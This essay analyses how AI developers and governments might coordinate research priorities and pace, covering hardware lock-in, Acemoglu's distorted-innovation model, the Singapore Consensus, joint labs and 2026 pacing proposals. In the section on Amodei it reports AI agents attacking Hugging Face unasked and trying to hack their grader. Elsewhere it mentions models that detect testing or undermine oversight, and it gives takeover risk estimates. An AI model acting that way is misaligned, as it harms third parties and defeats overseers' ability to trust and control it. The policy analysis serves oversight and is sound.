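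Arthur's result holds only if the returns to adoption keep growing. If they level off while some people still prefer the less popular technology, both can survive. Arthur's adopters also decide only for themselves, whereas an AI company with billions to spend can invest in a method for years before it pays. Lock-in is therefore a possibility to check for in each case. But when it does occur, competition causes it, because each adopter takes what is best at that moment.

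### Chips and the choice of methods

AI methods become cheaper to use as chips and software are built around them, so they are good candidates for lock-in. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI. By the end of the 1980s researchers had the standard way of training these networks and a layered design that was good at recognising images. But ordinary processors, which do most of their calculations one after another, were too slow.

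Graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games, do many calculations at once. Hooker recounts that in 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and that a year later other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Neural networks eventually succeeded, as a determinist would expect, but more than twenty years late, once hardware that engineers had designed for something else became available. Other good ideas may still lack suitable hardware.

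Chips and methods have since adapted to each other. Chipmakers now design for the calculations that neural networks use most, so a method that needs different ones is harder to test at large scale. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that runs efficiently on graphics chips. The inventors of Mamba, a well-known alternative from 2023, also wrote its core algorithm to suit those chips, and a challenger that ignored them would have been at a serious disadvantage from the start.

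In 2025, DeepSeek described in detail how hardware had influenced its V3 model. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek's engineers compressed the model's working memory, used less precise numbers for much of the arithmetic, and had the model use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text. But V3 was still a transformer, so the chips affected the details of the model more than the basic kind of system.

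The argument would face a larger test if programmes used very different chips. Chinese developers still rely heavily on American chips, so for now most leading programmes face the same hardware limits. If Chinese developers moved to domestic chips suited to different calculations, the two countries' methods might diverge, as the subjects of scientific papers did after 1914.

### Order and form

Even if the obviously valuable discoveries are sure to arrive, people still dispute whether competition also settles their order and form. The order could matter a great deal in AI. If a dangerous kind of system and a reliable way of controlling it were both certain to exist within twenty years, the system could still arrive ten years before the means of control, or ten years after.

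The form of a model's reasoning could matter as much. Some reasoning models write out their steps in words people can read, but developers might instead build models whose reasoning nobody can follow. If the two kinds performed equally well, competition would give developers no reason to choose between them, and an early lead like those in Arthur's model might decide which kind prevailed. If the unreadable kind were even slightly better, a determinist would expect developers only months apart to adopt it within a few releases. A group of programmes that wanted the readable kind would do best to act early, while switching was still easy, or to get every serious rival to join.

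## The case for agreeing on what to research

Even if competition determines which technologies people end up with, it may bring them in a dangerous order or in needlessly harmful forms. Some people therefore want AI programmes to agree on what to research. The most modest proposals would fund useful work that companies neglect, and the most ambitious would merge rival programmes into one.

### Why companies may choose badly

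Companies choose research by expected profit, which can be a poor guide to what benefits everyone. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) tried to measure how far the two differ. In his model, a fixed number of scientists can each improve one of two technologies that do similar jobs, such as fossil and clean energy. They own and profit from their improvements, so they move to whichever technology pays better until its product becomes so plentiful and cheap that the two pay equally. Acemoglu then works out how a planner who cared about everyone would divide the same scientists.

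Let n be how advanced technology 2 is compared with technology 1. His central formula gives the best n as a fraction of the actual one:

best n ÷ actual n = [ (m₁ ÷ m₂) × (1 − τ₂) ÷ (1 − τ₁) ]^(σ ÷ (1 − δσ))

Here m is the share of a product's price that is profit. A high m attracts scientists even if it only reflects a seller's power to charge high prices. τ is the harm a technology does to bystanders, as a fraction of what improving it adds to the economy's output. Scientists ignore this harm, which economists call an externality, because it falls on others. If both technologies are harmless and equally profitable, the part in square brackets equals 1, and the planner would change nothing.

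The exponent magnifies any error. It grows with σ, which measures how easily one technology can replace the other, and with δ, which measures how much past work in a field makes further work there easier. For automation, Acemoglu puts σ at 1.69 and δ at 0.23, which makes the exponent about 2.8. With a harm of 7%, the ratio should then be 18% below the actual one. If δσ is more than 1, the formula no longer applies and all research ends up in one technology, much as in Arthur's model of lock-in.

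Acemoglu estimated these quantities for three fields, using patents, medical articles and company accounts:

| Field | Where too much research goes | Why | Best ratio as a share of the actual one | Gain from correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Machines that replace workers, over tools that help them | Harm to workers who lose good jobs (7%) | 82% | 1% of consumption |
| Health care | Cures, over prevention | Profit is 63% of the price of cures and 32% for prevention | 43% | 6% of health-care consumption |
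| Energy | Fossil fuels, over clean energy | Climate damage within the United States (13%) | 44% | 3% of consumption |

For the energy result, Acemoglu counts only the 14% of the climate cost, $185 per tonne of carbon dioxide, that falls on the United States. If the whole world's losses are included, the best amount of research on fossil fuels is close to zero. The automation result is less certain. It assumes that typical workers earn about 15% more than they would need to be paid to take the job, and other choices of data and method give anything from 34% to 91%. Acemoglu calls all the estimates suggestive.

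His survey of earlier studies also counters the determinists by showing that the direction of research responds to policy. American health policies that enlarged the market for certain vaccines made clinical trials of them about 2.5 times as likely. A 1% larger market for a type of drug led to about 4% more new drugs of that type. Competition still determined which drugs companies developed, but governments had changed which ones were profitable.

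Acemoglu suspects that fashion also influences what AI researchers work on. Researchers win prestige by building systems that match human performance, so they may neglect tools that would make people more productive. He left this effect out of his estimates because it is hard to tell a fad from justified enthusiasm.

The Economic Innovation Group doubts that governments could safely act on arguments like these. Acemoglu and others worry about "so-so" technologies, such as supermarket self-checkouts, which replace workers without saving enough money to create jobs elsewhere. To discourage so-so AI, officials would have to predict whether a tool will help workers or replace them, and how it will affect hiring throughout the supply chain. The leading AI companies also know far more than officials, so they could shape the rules to keep out smaller competitors.

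Acemoglu accepts much of this. He thinks companies are better than governments at experimenting, and he cites evidence that open-ended American military research contracts produced more successful innovations than traditional ones. He would correct only distortions that people can measure and leave the choice of design to companies. That works well for carbon dioxide but less well for automation, where the harm depends on a forecast about jobs. AI safety has no agreed figure like the $185, so his model gives a reason to expect too little safety research but doesn't show how much more there should be. EIG's objection is also much weaker against funding neglected research than against regulating products, and EIG itself distinguishes the two.

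AI companies that bargain over a research agreement will consider the harm they do to each other, such as an accident that brings strict regulation on them all. Unlike Acemoglu's planner, they have much less reason to consider harm to everyone else. Left to themselves, they will probably agree on research that is cheap and protects the industry.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

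Bostrom suggested that people could make progress safer by changing its order, even if they can't stop it. Building on this idea in *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues advised governments, funders and companies to consider related technologies together, bring forward those that reduce a particular risk, and perhaps delay those that increase it. This works only where people can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, which Sandbrink and colleagues think is sometimes possible.

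In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg sorts protective technologies by how they reduce the danger. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology, as code locks do for nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies limit the damage without changing the dangerous technology itself, as vaccines do for engineered viruses. Substitutes do the same job with less risk, as solar power does for coal.

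Encryption is his clearest example. A powerful quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary machines, could break much of the encryption that protects messages, payments and state secrets. The US National Security Agency, Google and others are trying to put quantum-safe encryption in place before one is built.

Suppose a quantum computer that can break current encryption is 15 years away, switching to encryption that resists it will take eight years, and hospitals have to keep some records secret for ten years. A thief can copy encrypted records now and decrypt them once the computer exists. Records encrypted the old way in year 8, just before the switch, must stay secret until year 18, but the thief will be able to read them from year 15. Finishing the switch three years sooner would close the gap, and so would delaying the computer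 by three years.

Speeding up the defence is the easier option. The threat to current encryption follows from how quantum computers work, so people could foresee it long before anyone built a powerful one. The new encryption addresses the threat directly and is mostly software, so it costs little to distribute. Research on it also barely helps anyone build a quantum computer.

Protective research needs less agreement than restraint does. If ten funders judge a project independently and each has a 20% chance of backing it, the chance that at least one does is 89%. A dangerous project will therefore probably go ahead even though most funders rightly refuse, a problem Sandberg and Bostrom call the unilateralist's curse. A good defensive project is just as likely to go ahead under these conditions, because it also needs only one willing funder.

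An early push can also have lasting effects. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled, so five doublings cut it by about two-thirds. Early buyers therefore helped make solar power competitive with fossil fuels.

### When safety research also helps capability

AI is a harder case than encryption. Sandberg warns that the approach works less well for general-purpose technologies, which have mixed and unpredictable effects. Much AI safety research also makes AI more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. Developers later used it to turn language models into chatbots such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* reports that the company's best safety work came from its most capable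 models, and concludes that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should rise.

A made-up example shows what follows from this. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous after 100 units of capability research and that people can control it after 50 units of safety research. Programmes currently produce 10 units of capability research and 4 of safety research a year. Each extra project in the table adds some of both:

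| Extra project | Capability units a year | Safety units a year | AI becomes dangerous after | People can control it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 10.0 years | 12.5 years |
| Adds 1 capability, 3 safety | 11 | 7 | 9.1 years | 7.1 years |
| Adds 6 capability, 3 safety | 16 | 7 | 6.3 years | 7.1 years |
| Adds 4 capability, 1 safety | 14 | 5 | 7.1 years | 10.0 years |

A safety project can therefore help even if it adds more to capability than to safety. The project that adds 6 units of capability and 3 of safety shortens the dangerous period from two and a half years to less than one, because its ratio of safety to capability, one to two, is better than the existing ratio of four to ten. The project that adds 4 units of capability and 1 of safety has a worse ratio, one to four, and lengthens the period.

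The useful project also brings the danger forward by almost four years. Someone who thinks only technical research matters could accept that, but someone who thinks legislatures, schools and armies also need time to adapt might reject it, even if the two agree on every number in the table.

Nobody can measure real research in units like these, but the overlap helps show where shared money should go. Companies will fund safety work that improves their products even without an agreement. An agreement adds most for work that brings in no customers, such as finding ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models so that nobody can easily put it back.

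The principle can even favour faster AI development. Some people argue that a safe, superintelligent AI would help control the dangers of biotechnology and nanotechnology, and so should arrive before the most dangerous forms of either. Sandberg describes this argument as widely debated.

### The Singapore Consensus

Programmes that want to support neglected research together first have to agree on what it is. In April 2025 Singapore hosted a meeting for this purpose, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the result. A committee of eight wrote a draft and revised it over several rounds of comments, keeping to points with broad support. The document covers only technical research that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful", and leaves out policy. Employees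 of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI took part, as did researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. All of them spoke for themselves rather than for their employers.

The participants sorted research into measuring risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems already in use. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which followed a second meeting in May 2026 with people from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added a fourth area, society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse. They thought a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group joined those from American companies. Nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai is listed as a contributor, although all three release strong open-weight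 models and the safety of such models was a priority.

In their summary, Bengio and colleagues describe three priorities as critical:

- preventing and withstanding misuse, such as cyberattacks and sexual-abuse images
- making open-weight models safer
- finding tests and controls that work on models that can tell when they are being tested or can undermine oversight

They don't rank these three, and they also recommend several lines of research in each of seven policy areas, from child safety to AI agents in the economy. The list would give a laboratory with money for one more project little help in choosing it. People from rival companies and countries could probably agree on such a list more easily than on a ranking, because nobody has to give anything up to add a topic.

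Both editions identify "areas of mutual interest", in which competitors lose little by sharing results. The model is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus share safety information. AI developers could, for example, share filters that remove weapon-making instructions from training data, which would protect all of them and give none much of an advantage. But rivals also disagree least about this kind of research. Bengio and colleagues admit that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will achieve little unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

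There is little sign that any laboratory or funder has changed its research because of the Consensus. Even a close match between a company's projects and the list would be weak evidence that the list had shaped them, because the 2025 committee drew on research agendas from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI institute. The laboratories may have influenced the list more than it has influenced them.

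Joint funding is better evidence that rivals share a priority. The Alignment Project is an international fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. UK AISI reports that it awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Cummings (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* that OpenAI committed about £5.6 million and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contributed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, another joint call for proposals, offers up to $1 million per project for work on the dangers of many AI agents interacting. These funds are easy to agree on because rivals can support research without giving up any of their own plans, but for the same reason they probably leave most of the companies' own research unchanged.

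### One joint project

A joint project would go much further, because its members would choose their research together. In 2017 the psychologist Gary Marcus called for an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva where countries share the cost of machines that few could build alone. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). CERN publishes its results and has scientists from all over the world, while the Manhattan Project worked in secret to win a war. A "CERN for AI" could reduce rivalry between countries, but a single American or Western project might end rivalry among its members and intensify rivalry with China.

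In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, so it would have judged for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. The leading American companies are so close in capability that several could meet the two-year condition at once, and the promise doesn't settle who should then help whom.

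Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had left the promise out of its new principles, although the Charter was still on the company's website in June. Altman also wrote in April that AGI "makes people do crazy things" and that the only solution was to share it widely so that nobody had sole control. That is an argument against both merging with the leader and beating it.

Whether a joint project would speed up research depends on how much people already know. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that such a project works only once researchers have broken the problem into clear parts that many teams can tackle at once. The American government could have spent 40% of national income on nuclear weapons in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what to build, as researchers did by 1942. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the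 Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of national income, or some $80 billion a year for an economy the size of America's in 2020. CERN's Large Hadron Collider cost about $475 million a year to build.

Levin and Maas thought that AI had probably not reached this stage in 2020. Almost no leading laboratory described a full route to AGI, and none had even a few billion dollars a year, although several technology companies could easily have funded a laboratory that made a convincing case. That evidence is now out of date. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI investment in 2026 is on course to exceed the entire output of a top-30 national economy, or hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors now behave as if they can see a route, though they may be wrong, as the American military was when it funded a large AI programme in the 1980s. A government project on the scale of Apollo would no longer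 bring unprecedented money. It would mainly help by pooling chips, staff and results that rivals now keep from each other.

Levin and Maas also identified a problem of timing. While the route is unknown, governments can easily agree to cooperate because they gain little by going alone, but a joint project would achieve little. Once the route is clear, a joint project could achieve a great deal, but each government then has the strongest reason to build its own. Cooperation that had looked stable may therefore collapse at that point.

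If researchers don't yet know how to control very capable AI, a crash programme on safety would waste much of its money. It would make more sense to support many small attempts and work on dividing the problem into clearer parts. Agendas like the Singapore Consensus may be most useful for this, even if no company changes its plans at first.

The main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power, which worries Naam and Forethought. This objection is strongest against a national project, which other countries might see as a threat. Sharing control among many governments would reduce the danger, but it would also slow decisions and give each member a chance to block them.

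A single project could also be a single point of failure, though merging might reduce the most obvious risk, which is theft. Suppose each of five companies has a 10% chance of having its best model stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 41%. The companies' models are so close in capability that any of them would bring a thief almost to the frontier. One project with the same 10% risk would be safer, and it could afford better security.

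Mistakes of judgement are a stronger reason to worry about a single project. If its managers wrongly believed that a model was safe, no outsider would have a comparable model or enough experience to show them the mistake. Independent teams inside the project could help if the managers were willing to fund people who disagreed with them.

A joint laboratory that worked only on safety would avoid most of the danger of concentrated power. But if OpenAI is right that the best safety work is done with the most capable models, the laboratory would need access to them. It would have to either depend on developers, who could refuse, or train its own frontier models and become another competitor.

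## The case for agreeing on how fast to go

Programmes that agree only on speed can keep their own managers, projects and products. Supporters call this pacing, by which they mean slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, but not stopping it. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and the chairman of Google DeepMind had all endorsed it in some form.

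### What the employees asked for

The employees' short petition of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), starts from the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research, which might make capabilities grow faster than anyone can understand or control. People might then need more time, but competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow them all down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

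The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the signatories' request as one for brakes that people could use if necessary. The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down, and they left open how fast is too fast, what would show that it was time to brake, and who would decide.

That probably made it easier to sign. The 1,171 names on the statement's website include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the tools before the government gets involved. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

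Some signatories don't want AI to advance more slowly than it does now. One of them, Dean W. Ball, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Suppose AI now advances 10 units a year and automated research would raise this to 100. A limit of 30 would prevent most of the expected speed-up but still triple the present pace. Someone who thinks AI is already moving too fast would get little from such a limit.

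### Why Amodei changed his mind

When people proposed slowing AI in 2023, Amodei thought the idea made little sense. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind.

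Amodei writes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, has begun across the industry and is the main reason AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer. He also cites the attack that OpenAI's agents made in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack it. They worked as a group, some sacrificed themselves for its success, and they tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that a more capable group with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

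He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside assessors the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its promises.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify them.

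Anthropic could take the first step alone and committed to doing so. Amodei expected parts of the second step to be legally difficult without the government's help, because rivals that agree to hold back a product may break competition law. His preferred solution, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, is regulation that covers every American frontier company, including any that would not cooperate voluntarily.

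Amodei thinks today's models provide rich evidence of how AI goes wrong, and that one or two more years before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the risk. Developers would use the extra time for alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* adds security, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

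If he is right about 2023, a year of delay is worth more when the models are advanced enough for researchers to learn something from them. But the models are also more dangerous by then. Supporters of pacing therefore have to act after the models become useful to study but before people lose control of them, and nobody knows how long that period will last.

### A speed limit in law

In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) names five principles, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) spell out:

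- **Risk assessment:** companies would assess a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies, or organisations they license, would test for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release or a training run.
- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company would have to admit them.
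- **A speed limit on self-improvement:** a new frontier model could not help to build its successors for 60 to 90 days.
- **Pacing the frontier:** companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

The waiting period is the most specific of these. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has begun with a wait of 14 days and exempts safety work from it.

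A made-up example shows how the rule would work. A company has just finished a new model. With the old model's help, its researchers would need 120 days to build the next one, but the new model would speed them up. During the wait they carry on with the old model, and then they switch. The table gives the total time they need:

| Speed of research with the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
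|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 80 days | 85 days | 100 days | 110 days |
| 3 times as fast | 40 days | 49 days | 80 days | 100 days |
| 10 times as fast | 12 days | 25 days | 66 days | 93 days |

If the new model helps only a little, a 60-day wait sets the company back 20 days. If it makes research ten times as fast, the same wait makes the work take more than five times as long as it would have without the wait. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself quickly can therefore expect the rule to cause little delay, though it will be strict if they are wrong.

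But 66 days is still little more than half of the original 120. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, told TechCrunch that the waits were too short and that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". The table supports his view if the wait is 60 days. A 90-day wait would keep the pace much closer to the old one, and an agency could lengthen the wait if it noticed the problem in time.

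On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a shared cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Amodei's waiting period requires only a calendar and a record of which models a company uses for research, but the cap requires an agreed way to measure intelligence beyond the human level, which nobody has.

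### A limit on risk

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, would rather limit danger than speed, but its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) begins with rules that auditors could check more easily. The government could make companies use all their computing power to serve customers, which would amount to a pause. It could require them to use 70% of it for customers and 25% for safety research that they must publish, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. Or it could allow AI to help with AI research only if the model finished training at least about nine months earlier.

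The group's favourite regime, if a government could run it well, relies on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that a company's work in the coming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe. The government would combine their estimates and require every company to keep its risk below a limit. A company near the limit could slow down, monitor its models more closely, or choose a safer but less efficient design. It could speed up whenever it had strong evidence of safety.

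The researchers illustrate the regime with figures they describe as highly uncertain. They suppose that, at full speed, AI would go from fully automating coding to outperforming the top human experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that AI would irreversibly take over. Safety cases might reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, they put the allowable risk at roughly 1% per company per month. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

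If three companies run equal and independent risks for 18 months, a total risk of 75% works out at about 2.5% per company per month. Cutting the monthly risk to 1% gives a total of 42%, close to the group's figure. But slowing down would make the dangerous period longer. At 1% per company per month for 30 months, the total is 60%, and bringing it down to 40% would require a monthly risk of just under 0.6%. A slower pace therefore reduces the total risk only if the monthly risk falls by a larger factor than the period lengthens.

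The group expects companies to press assessors to find their models safe, and it warns that a hostile government could use assessors' subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. In November one of its own researchers, Westover (2026), argued against adopting the regime yet in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He writes that nobody knows how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. In his view, assessors would have to rely on judgement without a principled basis, and companies might continue as before "with a stamp of approval". He would start with blunter rules, such as barring models less than six months old from AI research.

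Altman said in September that OpenAI already writes safety cases before training runs that it expects to raise capabilities substantially, according to the Israeli news site ynet. The company writes these safety cases for itself, so the practice lacks the outside limit that the group's regime depends on.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* extends the plan to the whole world. The United States, China and others would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. They would publish all AI research and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier.

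### Ban or slow down

Senator Bernie Sanders says that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. He and Casar made this argument when they introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in September. The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and reviews in place. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill's supporters include employees of AI companies. One, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

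Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes it or how he would discover that he was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be good if every relevant country and company joined it. The answer would show whether Amodei and Sanders disagree only about what is practical or about whether safe superintelligence is possible and worth having. A treaty with China could not settle the second disagreement.

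The bill also needs a clear line between what it bans and what it allows. Its definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A broad reading of this could cover models already on sale. Pacing doesn't require one permanent line, but each threshold or safety case raises a smaller version of the same problem.

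Both plans would have to contend with President Trump, who called the warnings of catastrophe a hoax, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2% say too slowly. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, but overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

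### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to "go ahead" and slow down. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that the two companies hold a duopoly at the frontier and need nobody's permission. He said they already had good commercial reasons for caution, since customers prefer predictable models and a serious cyberattack could bring huge lawsuits. He suspected them of seeking regulatory capture, in which leading companies shape their industry's rules to protect themselves from competitors.

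In November he also argued that large developers can absorb the fixed cost of assessments and audits, but companies that make many small, specialised models cannot. A $20 million audit takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and 40% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million.

Lawmakers could spare small companies by regulating only the frontier, as Amodei proposes. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to that as well. He thinks the leading companies, which have many lawyers, would write the rules and then keep everyone else out. He also notes that Amodei writes a lot about controlling AI but doesn't discuss how to control the officials who could switch it off.

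The charge is more convincing against audits than against the waiting period. A ban on using the newest model for research would most slow the company with the best new model, and would hardly affect a small company that builds on other people's models. A cap on capabilities would favour the leaders more, because it could preserve their position, as Bellamy said of a freeze.

Sacks's claim that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow the frontier by themselves looks doubtful. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and says the last leads an index of coding agents. If the other two companies held back, Google would probably take the lead. Sacks also told them to agree not to build superintelligence, and mocked the idea that competition law stood in the way. Altman partly agrees. He thinks American companies can act without waiting for a law or an exemption, and that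 they need Washington mainly for international agreements.

The evaluators' independence is a separate worry. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative reports that some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, who is Amodei's sister. These ties are a good reason for a government to license several evaluators, with different funders, before giving any of them a say over competing AI companies. They don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and they don't justify having no evaluators.

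Anthropic's lobbying gives the critics better evidence than its family ties. In the autumn, a draft federal bill that the company had given to a few congressional offices leaked. According to Common Dreams, it would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI says this is the only federal bill Anthropic has backed, and that it contained none of the sensible ideas in Amodei's essays. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the ideas about pacing were too new for the company to know whether it could turn them into law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz accepts that a draft bill need not contain everything a company wants, but he thinks offering this one as a starting point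 suggests that Anthropic would settle for a compromise he finds unacceptable.

In his November essay, Amodei opposes much of the draft. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. Anthropic could answer the charge most clearly by supporting a bill with those terms.

### Losing to China

When reporters asked Trump about the threat from AI, he dismissed Amodei's concerns and said, "Whoever wins with AI wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that hasty regulation would lose the race to China, according to TheWrap. *Global Times*, a newspaper close to the Chinese government, called Amodei's plan a Cold War method meant to hold back China's technology and preserve American superiority, ynet reports. That reading is easy to reach because Amodei wants to seek agreement with China while keeping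 it from buying advanced chips.

Supporters of pacing reply that the United States could slow down for a while without losing its lead. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because Chinese developers rely so heavily on distilling American models and using American discoveries that they would have less to copy. American companies are also far from being able to keep a determined government out of their systems, so racing faster might give Chinese spies better models to steal. If China came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again.

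The reply is plausible but limited. Amodei wants one or two extra years, but the group estimates that an American slowdown can gain at most about one. A longer slowdown requires China's cooperation. Speeding up again safely would also be hard, because the race would resume with more capable models and a smaller lead.

### The charge of weakness

Mowshowitz accepts most of Amodei's principles but doubts they would bind anyone. Major developers already test their models and use outside testers. He thinks a company that wanted to cheat could write a risk report that met the rules but revealed little. He also thinks Anthropic prepares one safety document for California's law and relies on another for its own decisions, and that companies promised embedded evaluators full access but gave them less in order to protect trade secrets. These objections don't count against the waiting period, which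 leaves companies much less room for interpretation.

Mowshowitz disagrees more deeply with what Amodei calls the "race to the top". Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become more interested in the same practices. This is a way to influence rivals without an agreement, and it works best for the leading company. Amodei admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks the company is helping to accelerate a dangerous race while adding too little safety.

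### Two premises

The case for pacing assumes that developers would use the extra time for safety. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes the ability to restrain capabilities from progress on safety and from the ability to judge risk. Restraint only postpones the problem unless the other two improve in the meantime.

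There is some evidence that AI companies would use extra time well. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that it moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. This shows a company can use time well when it chooses to, but fixing known kinds of security flaw is easier than learning to align a model.

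Anthropic recently devoted about 6% of its research computing power to safety work, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. If it moved 30% of the rest to safety, the share would rise to about 34%, more than five times as much. A waiting period wouldn't require this shift, and the company could use the spare computing power to serve more customers.

The AI Futures Project's minimum for safety research is meant to prevent this. Companies could pass off capability research as safety work, so the proposal would require them to publish the code and results. A company that cheated would then be paying for research that also benefits its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid sharing them, which would make the findings less useful.

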